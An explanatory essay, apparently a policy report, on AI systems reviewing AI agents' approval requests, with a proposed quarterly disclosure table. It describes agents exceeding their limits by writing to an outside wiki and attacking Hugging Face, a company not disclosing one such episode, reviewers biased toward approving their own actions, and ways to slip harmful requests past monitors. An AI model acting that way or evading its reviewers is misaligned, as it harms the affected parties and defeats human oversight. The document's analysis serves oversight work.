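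Panels can be worthwhile. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. A company should compare a panel with its own best reviewer before paying for the panel, and should not treat a unanimous vote as near certainty.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A person may therefore catch an error that every model misses, provided they aren't too tired from answering prompts to check carefully.

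A reviewer's setup also affects its judgment. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. The bias was much weaker when the model saw the action in a new conversation, so a reviewer should start with a new one. Khullar and colleagues also found little bias when models judged work from elsewhere. Tests that use ready-made examples can therefore make a reviewer look better than it will be on its own model's actions, so both companies' figures of around 90 percent call for caution.

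METR's investigators saw a similar problem when they had to delegate most of their reading to AI agents, which often adopted the point of view of the agent under review without questioning it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reviewer can be misled and does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

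A company that relies on AI reviewers also keeps few people in reserve. If the reviewer broke down and all 20,000 questions an hour went to people, 30 people could answer only 1,200 of them. The agents would have to pause, which most can do safely, but the company should rehearse the pause.

The case for AI supervisors is strong for routine requests, because the realistic alternative is a tired person who approves almost everything. It is weakest for irreversible actions and for audits, where an error that both the agent and its AI supervisor miss does the most damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI's guide tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The time that AI reviewers save people is probably best spent checking a random sample of what the reviewers approved. If people find errors in that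 sample that the AI reviewers miss even when asked to look again, the reviewers share the agents' blind spots.

### A record to keep and publish

Companies that run many agents should keep six measures and publish them, say, every quarter.

| Measure | What it should include | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by type | Separate counts for commands, network access, file changes, outside tools and choices between plans | Whether the easy questions are disappearing and the hard ones remain |
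| Share that block | How many requests an agent waits on, and how long agents stand idle | How much the work depends on a prompt answer |
| Waiting times at the worst hour | The median, the slowest 5 percent and the oldest unanswered request | Whether the company can handle a surge |
| Sampled error rate | The sample size, who checked it, and separate rates for human and AI answers | Whether quick answers are also right |
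| Failures found by outsiders | The number, and the days until the company learned of each | What its own monitoring misses |
| Agents active per person | Agents actually running, divided by people on duty | How thinly the company spreads its staff |

Most of this should be easy to collect. OpenAI's documentation for Codex already sorts approval requests into types much like those in the first row. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures of this kind, but only as one-time disclosures, so they don't show a trend.

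Companies have less reason to volunteer failures found by outsiders than any other measure. In September 2026, after researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company promised a framework for reporting such behavior. The number of days a company takes to discover a failure also matters. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company in METR's investigation, until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst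 ones or at least review the results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Companies may object, as several robotaxi companies did, that these numbers reveal trade secrets. They could also argue that the numbers help attackers. That second objection has some merit, because someone who knows when reviewers are slowest could flood them with harmless requests and hide a harmful one among them. Companies could remove most of that risk by publishing the worst hour's waiting time without saying when it occurred.

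As with robotaxis, a company could shorten its published wait times by approving faster, or improve its ratio by counting idle agents. The record includes the error rate and leaves idle agents out of the ratio to guard against both.
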